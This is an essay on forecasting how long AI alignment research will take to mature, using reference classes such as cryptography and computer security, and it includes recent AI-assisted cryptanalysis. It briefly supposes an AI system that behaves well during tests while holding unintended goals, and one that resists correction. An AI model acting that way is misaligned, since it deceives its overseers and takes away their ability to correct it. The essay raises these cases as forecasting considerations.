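# Reference-class tennis: choosing historical fields to compare with AI alignment

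## Forecasting from similar cases, and the dispute over which cases are similar

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. People have worked on it deliberately for ten to twenty-five years, depending on which publication counts as the start, but do not yet have methods that an ordinary engineer can apply and count on. Funders and governments that have to plan around the field want to know how many more years it needs. One way to estimate this is to look up how long older research fields took to develop such methods.

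Older fields took very different lengths of time to mature, so people who expect alignment to mature soon and people who expect a long wait can each point to a field that supports their view. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the set of past cases they treat as similar to the current one. They call it reference-class tennis when each side in a dispute answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion.

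### The planning fallacy and the method meant to cure it

People underestimate the time and cost of their own projects and overestimate the benefits. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues call this the planning fallacy. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that the costs of large transport projects overran forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. Flyvbjerg attributes this to optimism and to planners who skew their figures to win approval, since errors caused by poor data would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved.

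Kahneman and Dan Lovallo give the standard illustration in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and Yudkowsky reprints the passage in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007). In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked each member to write down how many months the team would need to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member who was an expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and say how long they had taken from the same stage.

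The expert answered, with some discomfort, that about 40% of those teams had given up. He could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked whether the present team was better than the others, he said he thought it was slightly below average. The team dropped the subject and carried on. It finished about eight years later, more than three times its most pessimistic estimate, and according to Flyvbjerg, schools rarely used the result.

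The expert had known these statistics all along, yet he had still written an estimate of about two years on his slip. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman stresses that one man held two completely different views of the same problem. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case itself, while an outside view is based on how similar past cases turned out.

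Experiments on smaller tasks show the same gap. *Inside/Outside View* (2021), a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two. In the first, students who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so detailed planning made the forecasts worse. In the second, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline but completed them one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so their own experience would have given them an accurate forecast.

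Reference-class forecasting turns the expert's answer into a procedure. Flyvbjerg sets out three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable with the new one.
2. Collect their outcomes and work out the probability distribution.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

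In the third step, the forecaster moves their own guess towards the class average and widens their range of uncertainty towards the spread of the class, while leaving some room for what is particular to the case. For example, Kahneman and Lovallo took the expert's 40% to imply a roughly even chance of failure, presumably because he had rated the team below average.

This procedure avoids both optimism and salesmanship because it doesn't require people to judge their own skill or imagine the obstacles ahead. But someone still has to choose the reference class. Flyvbjerg thinks the method helps most with projects that use well-known technology but are new to the people attempting them, such as a region's first large plant. He concedes that the choice gets harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. Both problems apply to alignment, which involves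 unfamiliar technology and could have outcomes without precedent.

### One case belongs to many classes

Philosophers knew about the difficulty with the first step long before forecasters met it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that one can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Many philosophers treat this as a fatal objection to defining probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts face versions of the same problem. A forecaster who reports a personal degree of belief instead of counting frequencies therefore still faces it.

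Suppose a case belongs to two classes, R₁ and R₂, and outcome A occurs in 20% of R₁ and 80% of R₂. The forecaster wants P(A | R₁ ∩ R₂), the frequency of A among cases that belong to both classes, but the two known frequencies do not determine it. If the overlap is small, that frequency could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

LessWrong readers used the example of a bear to debate which reference class to choose. In a comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a post by the pseudonymous writer taw, one reader noted that a bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are not dangerous, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are. Taw replied that the great majority of carnivorous predators are tiny insects and similar animals, which makes that class the safer of the two. Another reader recommended intersecting the candidate classes to get a smaller, more relevant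 one.

Intersecting reference classes works until no other cases are left to compare. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) uses the life expectancy of Kim Jong Un, then 37, as an example. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators would be a more relevant class, and dictators of small countries more relevant still, but narrowing it further to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme leaves only Kim.

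Bayes' theorem shows where the forecaster's discretion comes in. Peter de Blanc wrote it out in a comment under Yudkowsky (2008), *The Outside View's Domain*. For a hypothesis H, data D about the case and background information I,

P(H | D, I) ∝ P(H | I) × P(D | H, I).

A forecaster who takes an outside view effectively reports P(H | I), the probability of a hypothesis given background information, and leaves out D, the details of the case. Moving a fact from D to I changes the answer, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Two forecasters can therefore both take an outside view of alignment and look to different fields. One includes in I that alignment is a branch of computer science, ignores the ethical questions it raises as detail, and looks up cryptography. The other includes the ethical questions, ignores the computer science, and looks up bioethics.

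### How the game got its name

The dispute that produced the phrase "reference-class tennis" began with almost the same question people now ask about alignment. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 message to the extropy-chat mailing list, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that produces an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

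Yudkowsky (2005), in the same thread, denied that any outside view of AI's arrival exists. He argued that the method needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution. Kahneman's committee had such data because other teams writing school curricula were the obvious comparison. Where no class is obvious, he argued, the person assembling one usually already has an answer in mind, which influences which cases seem relevant. Hanson had suggested using events that their predictors described as unlike anything else, and counting how often and how soon those events happened. Yudkowsky asked why not use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

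Hanson (2005) pointed out in reply that Kahneman and Lovallo had not required near-identical cases. They had warned of the opposite error, that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful statistics are available. Hanson added that simple linear models often beat expert intuition even though the world is not linear, so even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement. This is a fair reading of Kahneman and Lovallo, and it answers the demand for near-identical cases. But the evidence for linear models comes from problems where researchers could score hundreds of predictions, so it gives less support to forecasts based on a handful of cases.

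Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue shifted the argument to disagreements between two outside views. A character called Plato argues that life follows death as waking follows sleep, and dismisses every objection as special pleading, like that of software managers whose projects run late. His opponent asks why life is not like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Two people who each appeal to a "self-evident" class cannot persuade each other, whereas arguing about the internal workings of the thing at least produces claims that evidence could test. Yudkowsky ends with a good point from Plato, that two people who agree about the internals may both be wrong, and either outside view might have been nearer the truth.

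The phrase goes back at least to November 2009, when Yudkowsky remarked in a comment on taw's post that many disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis." He explained that people's beliefs rest partly on intuition, and when they try to share an intuition they point to the cases that trained it. taw replied that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect, because people are spectacularly bad at inside views. The supporting examples were predicted disasters, including mass starvation from overpopulation and collapse from oil shortage, whose forecasters had detailed reasons but were wrong about the scale of the suffering. Hanson proposed settling the dispute by collecting a history of disputed topics, coding each for the features people appeal to, and checking which rules of thumb picked the winner.

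In January 2010, taw argued in the post "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable" that belief in a coming "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whose success rate taw put at zero. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) compared this class with two others. Hanson had grouped advanced AI with earlier jumps in the speed of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860, and the industrial economy went from doubling in 58 years to doubling in about 15. Continuing the series gives a next phase that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that forecasts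 of more of the same look absurdly timid in hindsight. Whatever happens, one of the three classes will turn out to have been the "right" one, though nobody could have known which beforehand.

He argued that the outside view works when there are many past cases, the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other, and much the same causes produced them all. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Forecasts about homework and Christmas shopping meet these conditions. When a case doesn't meet them, he argued, a reference class is only an analogy, and calling it the "outside view" hides the inside-view reasoning used to choose it.

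Hanson objected, in the comments, to the suggestion that he had been trying to end discussion. He had written at length on the subject and kept engaging with the replies. He argued that inside and outside views differ in degree. In his account, outside views use abstractions close to the surface that are widely known to be useful, while inside views use internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He thought the debate should be about how well grounded each abstraction is. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson usually did not shut debate down, and suggested listing the underlying events without their labels to see how much they still imply about the new event.

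A class containing both cryptography and bioethics easily passes one part of the barrel test, because the two fields have so little in common that alignment hardly differs from either more than they differ from each other. But the class has few cases, their outcomes vary widely, and it is doubtful that the same forces set their pace. On the other hand, the question about alignment is much more ordinary than the one Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed, which concerned an event without precedent. There are many precedents for how long a group of researchers takes to solve a hard problem, and the people making the estimate are prone to the same optimism as Kahneman's committee.

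### Attempts to stop playing

Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, accepts that last use of past cases and is wary of most others. *The Outside View isn't magic* (Armstrong 2017) treats the outside view as informal regression. One could describe each past project by its staff, budget, objective, incentives and initial time estimate, then fit a model to the actual durations. The outside view is a reminder that the forecaster's own model leaves something out or that the forecaster is biased. Once a good explanatory model exists, Armstrong argues, there is no need to debate which past cases are similar. His example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching more. People understand how that happens, so they can also see where the law will fail. No shoe factory falsifies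 its sales to shift a central bank's figure for the whole economy, because its own share is too small to matter.

Research fields are far from that. A regression with four features on four fields will fit perfectly whatever the durations were, and will predict nothing. Armstrong similarly objects that Hanson's growth series has few points, possibly chosen after the fact, and joins transitions that already have decent separate explanations. Armstrong still accepts evidence about human bias, because the bias carries over from one subject to another. That evidence supports lengthening alignment researchers' own estimates, but it does not show by how much.

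Manheim, who has competed as a superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record in prediction tournaments), doubts that one can choose a reference class without a model. Demographers, political scientists and equity analysts would each use real expertise to sort the world into different classes. When Tesla's shares stood at $1,800, they had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, so their recent history was a poor guide to their future price. Manheim instead used the price range implied by traded options, and reports that on such questions he beat forecasters who had built their own models from historical prices. He generally advises consulting several models. One reader still wanted to know how to weigh them, and offered $100 to anyone who could work it out.

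Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". According to the summary in *Inside/Outside View*, he thought its meaning had expanded too far and that more precise words should replace it. People were using the term for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and even distrusting a claim because it sounded strange, and each use drew credibility from an experimental result about something else. Under his proposal, someone who says "on the outside view, alignment needs decades" would have to name the fields and dates they are relying on, though the proposal doesn't settle which fields to compare with alignment.

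In the 2023 interview, Kahneman advised choosing more than one class and looking at the statistics for all of them, which he said was probably what Flyvbjerg would recommend. If the statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they disagree, "you need to do some more thinking." They disagree for alignment, so the forecaster first has to specify exactly what they are timing.

### Four milestones, and how old alignment is

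Kahneman asked his committee for the date of a completed draft at the Ministry of Education because, as he says, one has to define exactly what one means. "Maturity" is much vaguer. One person may count a field as mature when it has journals and professors, another only when its products work, and the two dates can be decades apart. Four milestones put unlike fields on one scale:

1. First deliberate work: the year people first set out to work on the field's problem.
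2. Agreed standard of success: the point at which most researchers share a definition of what counts as a solution.
3. Self-sustaining field: the field attracts money and people without depending on a small group.
4. Dependable practice: ordinary practitioners can apply the field's methods, and the methods work in use.

The last three milestones need not arrive in that order. A field can hold well-attended conferences for years while its members disagree about what a solution would look like. Some fields never reach the fourth milestone, or have not reached it yet. Statisticians call these censored cases, because we know only that the time to reach the milestone is longer than the time observed. Leaving them out makes the average look too short, and the curriculum expert avoided this by starting his answer with the teams that gave up.

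For alignment, even the first milestone is open to argument. Read literally, the definition of first deliberate work points to Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), a book-length attempt to work out how to design an AI whose goals would stay benevolent. That makes the field 25 years old in 2026. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out practical research problems for people who build machine-learning systems, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the task. Counting from that paper makes the field ten years old. Either date is defensible as long as the comparison field is dated the same way. A forecaster who dates cryptography from its first isolated pioneer but alignment from 2016 adds fifteen years to the forecast without justification.

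How much the start year matters depends on how widely maturation times vary within the class. By the rule of thumb that fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, a 2001 start leaves 5 to 15 years from 2026, and a 2016 start leaves 20 to 30. When times vary more widely, subtracting the field's age gives the wrong answer, because a field still immature at 25 has already taken longer than the fastest ones. The right comparison is with fields that were also immature at that age, just as Kahneman asked the expert about teams at the same stage. If T is the time a field takes to mature and t is its present age, the forecaster wants P(T ≤ t + s | T > t), the probability that it will mature within s more years given that it has not yet done so.

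In a made-up example, five fields needed 12, 20, 30, 40 and 60 years. At age ten, all five are unfinished, and the median time remaining is 20 years. At age 25, only the three slowest are unfinished, with 5, 15 and 35 years to go, so the median is 15. The fifteen-year disagreement about when alignment began therefore changes this forecast by five years, compared with fifteen under the 30-to-40-year rule.

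## Cryptography

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret and verify who sent them despite capable adversaries. A forecaster who sees alignment as a branch of computer science will probably consider it first. Its papers and standards are easy to date, but its estimated time to maturity still ranges from one to 75 years, depending on which events the forecaster counts.

### Choosing a start and a finish

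People have written in cipher for more than two thousand years, so dating the field from the first deliberate work puts its start in antiquity, which is no use for forecasting. Two later dates are more plausible. "Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems", published in 1949 by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, treated secrecy as a mathematical property that a cipher either has or lacks. "New Directions in Cryptography", published in 1976 by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, showed how two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. Until then, most serious work on ciphers was done inside governments, and the 1976 paper drew in universities.

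The field became self-sustaining around 1982, when researchers founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which still runs the main conferences. That same year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali presented the definition of security that became the field's agreed standard of success. They published the full version in 1984.

The start of dependable practice in cryptography could be dated to 1977, 2001 or 2024. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks came to rely on it. But its key was only 56 bits long, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys. In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to replace DES. In 2024 NIST published its first main standards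 for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods that most of the internet uses.

| Event | Milestone it could mark | Years from Shannon (1949) | Years from Diffie and Hellman (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1977 | Dependable practice, early reading | 28 | 1 |
| Research association, 1982 | Self-sustaining field | 33 | 6 |
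| Goldwasser and Micali's definition, 1984 | Agreed standard of success | 35 | 8 |
| AES, 2001 | Dependable practice | 52 | 25 |
| Post-quantum standards, 2024 | Dependable practice against quantum computers | 75 | 48 |

Secrecy, rather than difficulty, explains part of the 27-year gap between the two starting dates. Mathematicians at the British signals agency GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency kept the work secret until 1997. Counting from Shannon therefore includes years when few people outside governments worked on the problem.

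Alignment's two candidate starting points match cryptography's fairly naturally. "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) was an early attempt at a general theory, like Shannon's paper, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) brought in mainstream researchers, as Diffie and Hellman's paper did. If AES marks the point when cryptography reached dependable practice, the Shannon pairing gives a date of 2053 for alignment and the Diffie–Hellman pairing gives 2041. Crossing the pairs gives 2026 or 2068.

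The Diffie–Hellman pairing also implies that alignment researchers would have an agreed standard of success in 2024. They still do not have one, so alignment is already behind the faster schedule. This delay is a reason to distrust the 2041 date as well.

### What an agreed standard looks like

A standard of success must state what a scheme has to achieve, and against whom, precisely enough that two people judging independently would agree. Shannon defined such a standard, perfect secrecy, in 1949. A cipher meets it if P(M | C) = P(M), meaning that seeing the ciphertext C doesn't change the probability of any possible message M. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the ciphertext. However, the key must be at least as long as the message and can't be reused, so almost no practical cipher could meet the standard.

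Goldwasser and Micali kept Shannon's idea but assumed the attacker has limited computing power. In the lecture slides *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Evans (2019) summarizes their definition, called semantic security: an adversary who has intercepted the ciphertext has no advantage over one who hasn't.

Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing works half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

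|P(correct guess) − 1/2|.

Let n be the length of the key. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n has an advantage that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ, however large c is.

This definition immediately ruled out schemes that had looked good. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, including the attacker. If a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker can encrypt both candidate messages and see which result matches. RSA, the best-known public-key method, has this flaw in its original form. However hard it is to recover the private key, an eavesdropper who knows that the message is either "buy" or "sell" can work out which it is. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali instead encrypted one bit at a time and gave each 1 and each 0 many possible ciphertexts. Without the private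 key, an attacker with limited computing power cannot tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0 any better than by guessing, provided that a certain problem in number theory is hard.

Once cryptographers had this definition, their results could build on each other. They could prove that anyone who wins the game against a new scheme could also solve a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Other people could then use the scheme as a component without repeating the analysis, and a single winning attacker was enough to refute a claim of security. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (Micali, Rackoff and Sloan, 1987) showed that three separately formulated definitions, including this one, are equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the right idea.

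The original definition still needed strengthening because it assumed an attacker who only listens, while a real one can also send altered ciphertexts to a server and watch how it responds. Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published a definition that covers such attackers in 1991. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that these attacks were practical by describing how to decrypt a recorded web session with about a million altered ciphertexts. If the agreed standard dates from 1991, it came 42 years after Shannon's 1949 paper and 15 years after Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper.

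NIST used the stronger definition when it asked for post-quantum encryption schemes in 2016. Because the target was written down, teams around the world could compete and attack each other's entries. Even so, the process took eight years. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a timeline the agency keeps current, lists five conferences on the subject between April 2018 and April 2024.

Not all of cryptography depends on such proofs, though. DES was in use before Goldwasser and Micali wrote their definition, and nobody has proved that breaking AES would require solving some famous hard problem. People trust AES because cryptanalysts, the researchers who try to break ciphers, have attacked it since before 2001 without finding a practical method. This is encouraging for alignment, because it suggests that a field can reach dependable practice without proving that its methods work. But cryptanalysts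 did agree on what counted as a break, namely any attack faster than trying every key. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found such an attack on AES, but it is only about four times faster, so no computer could carry it out.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The best reason to compare alignment with cryptography is that both have to deal with an intelligent adversary. Engineers can test a bridge under typical loads because nobody is choosing the loads to make it fail. An attacker looks for the weakest point, so good average performance is little evidence of security. In alignment, the adversary could be the AI system itself, if it has picked up goals its developers did not intend and is capable enough to behave well during tests. Some alignment theorists already work like cryptographers. In research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem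 of getting a model to report the information it holds internally, one person proposes a training method and another tries to describe a case in which it would fail.

A single flaw can also be fatal in both fields. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum contest, used ideas that cryptographers had studied for over a decade. Researchers then found an attack that broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). SIKE had not weakened gradually beforehand. If alignment methods fail like this, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that they are sound.

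The main objection is that cryptographers can write down what they want. "The attacker cannot tell which of two messages this is" fits in a sentence and translates directly into mathematics. Nobody has an equivalent for "the system reliably pursues what its users intend", partly because users often haven't worked out what they intend. Evans similarly notes that cryptographers specify the attacker's goals, information, permitted actions and resources, and asks whether machine-learning security researchers can ever be as precise.

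Cryptographers also choose the problems their schemes rely on. They can use factoring or any other problem that seems hard, and abandon it if it turns out to be easy. They can often make an attack take enormously more computation by lengthening the key slightly. Alignment researchers have to work with whatever systems AI companies train, and know of no setting that works like key length.

Both differences suggest that alignment will take longer than cryptography did. But very few researchers worked openly on cryptography for much of the period, so little work happened in some years.

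### "Pre-Shannon" or the 1990s

People who agree on comparing a field to cryptography can still disagree about how far along that field is. The clearest example concerns adversarial machine learning, a field related to alignment that studies how attackers fool models, for instance by changing an image slightly so that a model mislabels it.

Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google who had broken many published defences against such attacks, took up the question in a 2019 talk. Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, asked whether the field was like cryptography in the 1990s, answered "Maybe not", and placed it before Shannon. One reason was the success rate that each field tolerates, in figures Carlini credits to Evans:

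| Field | Attacker's chance of success by design | Chance at which researchers call it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (half the time) | 2⁰ (every time) |

The other reason concerned definitions. Carlini showed altered images that were all the same mathematical distance from the original, apparently to show that this distance poorly measures how much a person would notice. If so, the field had not settled what its defences should protect against. *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2021) repeated the "pre-Shannon" verdict and added that models also fail on ordinary input changes that no attacker made.

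The security expert Bruce Schneier did choose the 1990s. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), he observed that machine learning is easy to attack and that researchers break most defences soon after publication. He wrote that cryptography was like that in the 1990s, until people understood better how attack and defence interact. The essay is often dated 2023, when Schneier reposted it, but it first appeared in May 2020, so the two placements are about a year apart.

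Neither writer turned his comparison into a forecast, but both comparisons imply dates. If 2019 corresponds to 1949 at the latest, the equivalent of Goldwasser and Micali's definition arrives in 2054 or later, and the equivalent of AES in 2071 or later. If 2020 corresponds to some year in the 1990s, the equivalent of the definition should already exist, and the equivalent of AES should arrive between 2022 and 2031. The two specialists compared the same research with the same older field, but the dates they imply are at least 40 years apart.

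Schneier was describing how quickly attacks and defences replaced each other, while Carlini was asking whether anyone could say what a successful defence is. Schneier concedes much of Carlini's point, calling machine learning "a sloppy misunderstood mess" and nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography. Carlini's question is more useful for estimating alignment's timeline, because a fast exchange of attacks and defences shows that a field is busy, but cryptographers in the 1990s also had a definition of a successful defence. Still, the dates implied by "pre-Shannon" are probably too late, since machine learning has far more researchers than open cryptography had in the 1950s.

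### Whether cryptography is finished

All these intervals assume that cryptography did mature. "Another Look at 'Provable Security'" (2007), by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, raised doubts about the field's proofs. A proof of security shows only that breaking a scheme is as hard as some other problem, for the kind of attacker the proof describes. It can also be wrong. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a proof for a widely used form of RSA encryption in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in it in 2001, which others then repaired for RSA. A correct proof can still be so loose that it guarantees nothing at the key lengths people use.

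Recent work gives this criticism more support. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search published schemes for flaws and then checked the candidate flaws themselves. Eight schemes either broke at settings their designers had specified or lacked properties their designers had claimed. In one electronic voting protocol, for example, a voter under threat could not hide how they had voted. Every failure lay in what the designers had built on top of the underlying hard problems, none of which was broken.

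A deeper attack came in July 2026 against HAWK, a candidate in another NIST contest, this one for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its security rested on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert on lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove most of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The designers confirmed the attack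 and withdrew HAWK on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK was never in use, so its withdrawal mainly shows that the review process works. The lattice results Anthropic published on November 30 concern standards already in use. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern allows shorter keys. Two of NIST's 2024 standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on such lattices. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, the running time is n^O(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than the exponential time people had expected.

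Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST did not accept longer keys in exchange for lattices with less structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, is less alarmed about the standards themselves in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much slower than older attacks that are themselves impractical. The new speed-up also comes from growth in n, while the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. CIRG still expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic told Reuters that its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen, according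 to a report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026).

Aaronson and CIRG largely agree on the facts but emphasise different ones, and the field's agreed standard doesn't settle whose emphasis is right. The standard requires schemes to resist attackers whose running time is a fixed power of n, and the new algorithm is slower than that. The attack therefore doesn't formally show that the schemes fail the standard, but it has changed what experts think of them. The standard also doesn't determine whether a particular key length is secure, which is close to Koblitz and Menezes's complaint.

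In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward the deadline for switching their own systems to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. On December 2, the US National Security Agency had called for the switch in national security systems to be sped up immediately.

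Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that cryptography's foundations are crumbling. In her view, confidence in cryptography should rest on how well systems withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, not on an absence of attacks. By that test, cryptography reached dependable practice in 2001, 52 years after Shannon, and has maintained it by replacing methods as they weaken. If dependable practice instead means methods that nobody will have to replace, cryptography is a censored case, because it has not reached that point 77 years after Shannon, or 50 after Diffie and Hellman.

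Which reading suits alignment depends on whether people would have the chance to replace a method that failed. Cryptographers have usually had that chance. SIKE and HAWK were broken before anyone depended on them, and the companies expect to have time to move away from the algorithms in the December statement. An AI system that had the wrong goals and could resist correction might not give people that time, in which case 52 years is too short a comparison.

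## Computer security

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and their data under their owners' control when other people try to read, change or disable them. It uses some tools from cryptography, and many researchers work in both fields. A forecaster who picks cryptography because it has intelligent adversaries could just as reasonably pick security, which faces the same adversaries and, like alignment, deals with whole systems. The choice matters a great deal to the forecast, because after more than fifty years people still disagree about whether security has reached dependable practice.

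### From a locked room to a verified kernel

Early computers mostly ran one job at a time, so an organisation could protect secret data by locking the machine in a room and controlling who went in. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from distant terminals, and a locked door no longer kept them out of each other's files. The US Defense Department's research agency formed a task force on the problem in October 1967. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Defense Science Board, 1970), is usually called the Ware report after its editor, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. It treated security as a matter of designing the whole system and held that software safeguards alone would not be enough. In *Perspectives on Trusted Computer Systems* (1988), Ware dated the concept of computer security to 1967. The candidate starting years, 1967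 and 1970, are therefore only three years apart, compared with 27 for cryptography.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out what became the field's central design idea, the reference monitor. This part of the system checks every attempt by a program to access data. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to check completely.

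Work on such systems contributed to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. It came out in 1983, and the Defense Department issued a revised version as a standard in 1985, according to Chokhani (1992). It sorted computer systems into seven classes. The highest, A1, required a manufacturer to verify the system's design mathematically.

Computer security's main research symposium had begun in 1980, but the military still provided much of the field's funding. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between machines and disabled thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet. The Defense Department responded by funding a permanent emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University. By then companies were also selling antivirus software to the public, so security no longer depended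 on a few military sponsors.

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. A kernel is the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. The team had built roughly what Anderson asked for 37 years earlier, though their proof assumed that the hardware and some other components worked correctly.

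The last two columns add each interval to alignment's two candidate starting years.

| Event | Milestone it could mark | Years from the Ware report (1970) | Alignment, from 2001 | Alignment, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First research symposium, 1980 | Self-sustaining field, early reading | 10 | 2011 | 2026 |
| Orange Book, 1983 | Agreed standard of success, on paper | 13 | 2014 | 2029 |
| Morris worm and emergency team, 1988 | Self-sustaining field | 18 | 2019 | 2034 |
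| seL4, 2009 | Dependable practice for one small component | 39 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Not yet reached, 2026 | Dependable practice for ordinary systems | more than 56 | after 2057 | after 2072 |

If dependable practice means ordinary systems that hold up against attack, security is a censored case because it has not reached that point yet. Keeping it in the reference class makes a big difference to the forecast. Counting from 2016, alignment would mature in 2041 on cryptography's fastest schedule and at least 31 years later on security's.

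### A standard without agreement

When the Orange Book came out, only 13 years after the Ware report, researchers were already arguing about the definition of security it relied on, so it was less of an agreed standard of success than it looks. The definition came from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s for military secrets. Its two main rules forbid users from reading anything above their clearance and programs from writing secret data into a less secret file. A system counts as secure if it starts in a state that obeys the rules and remains in such a state after every step.

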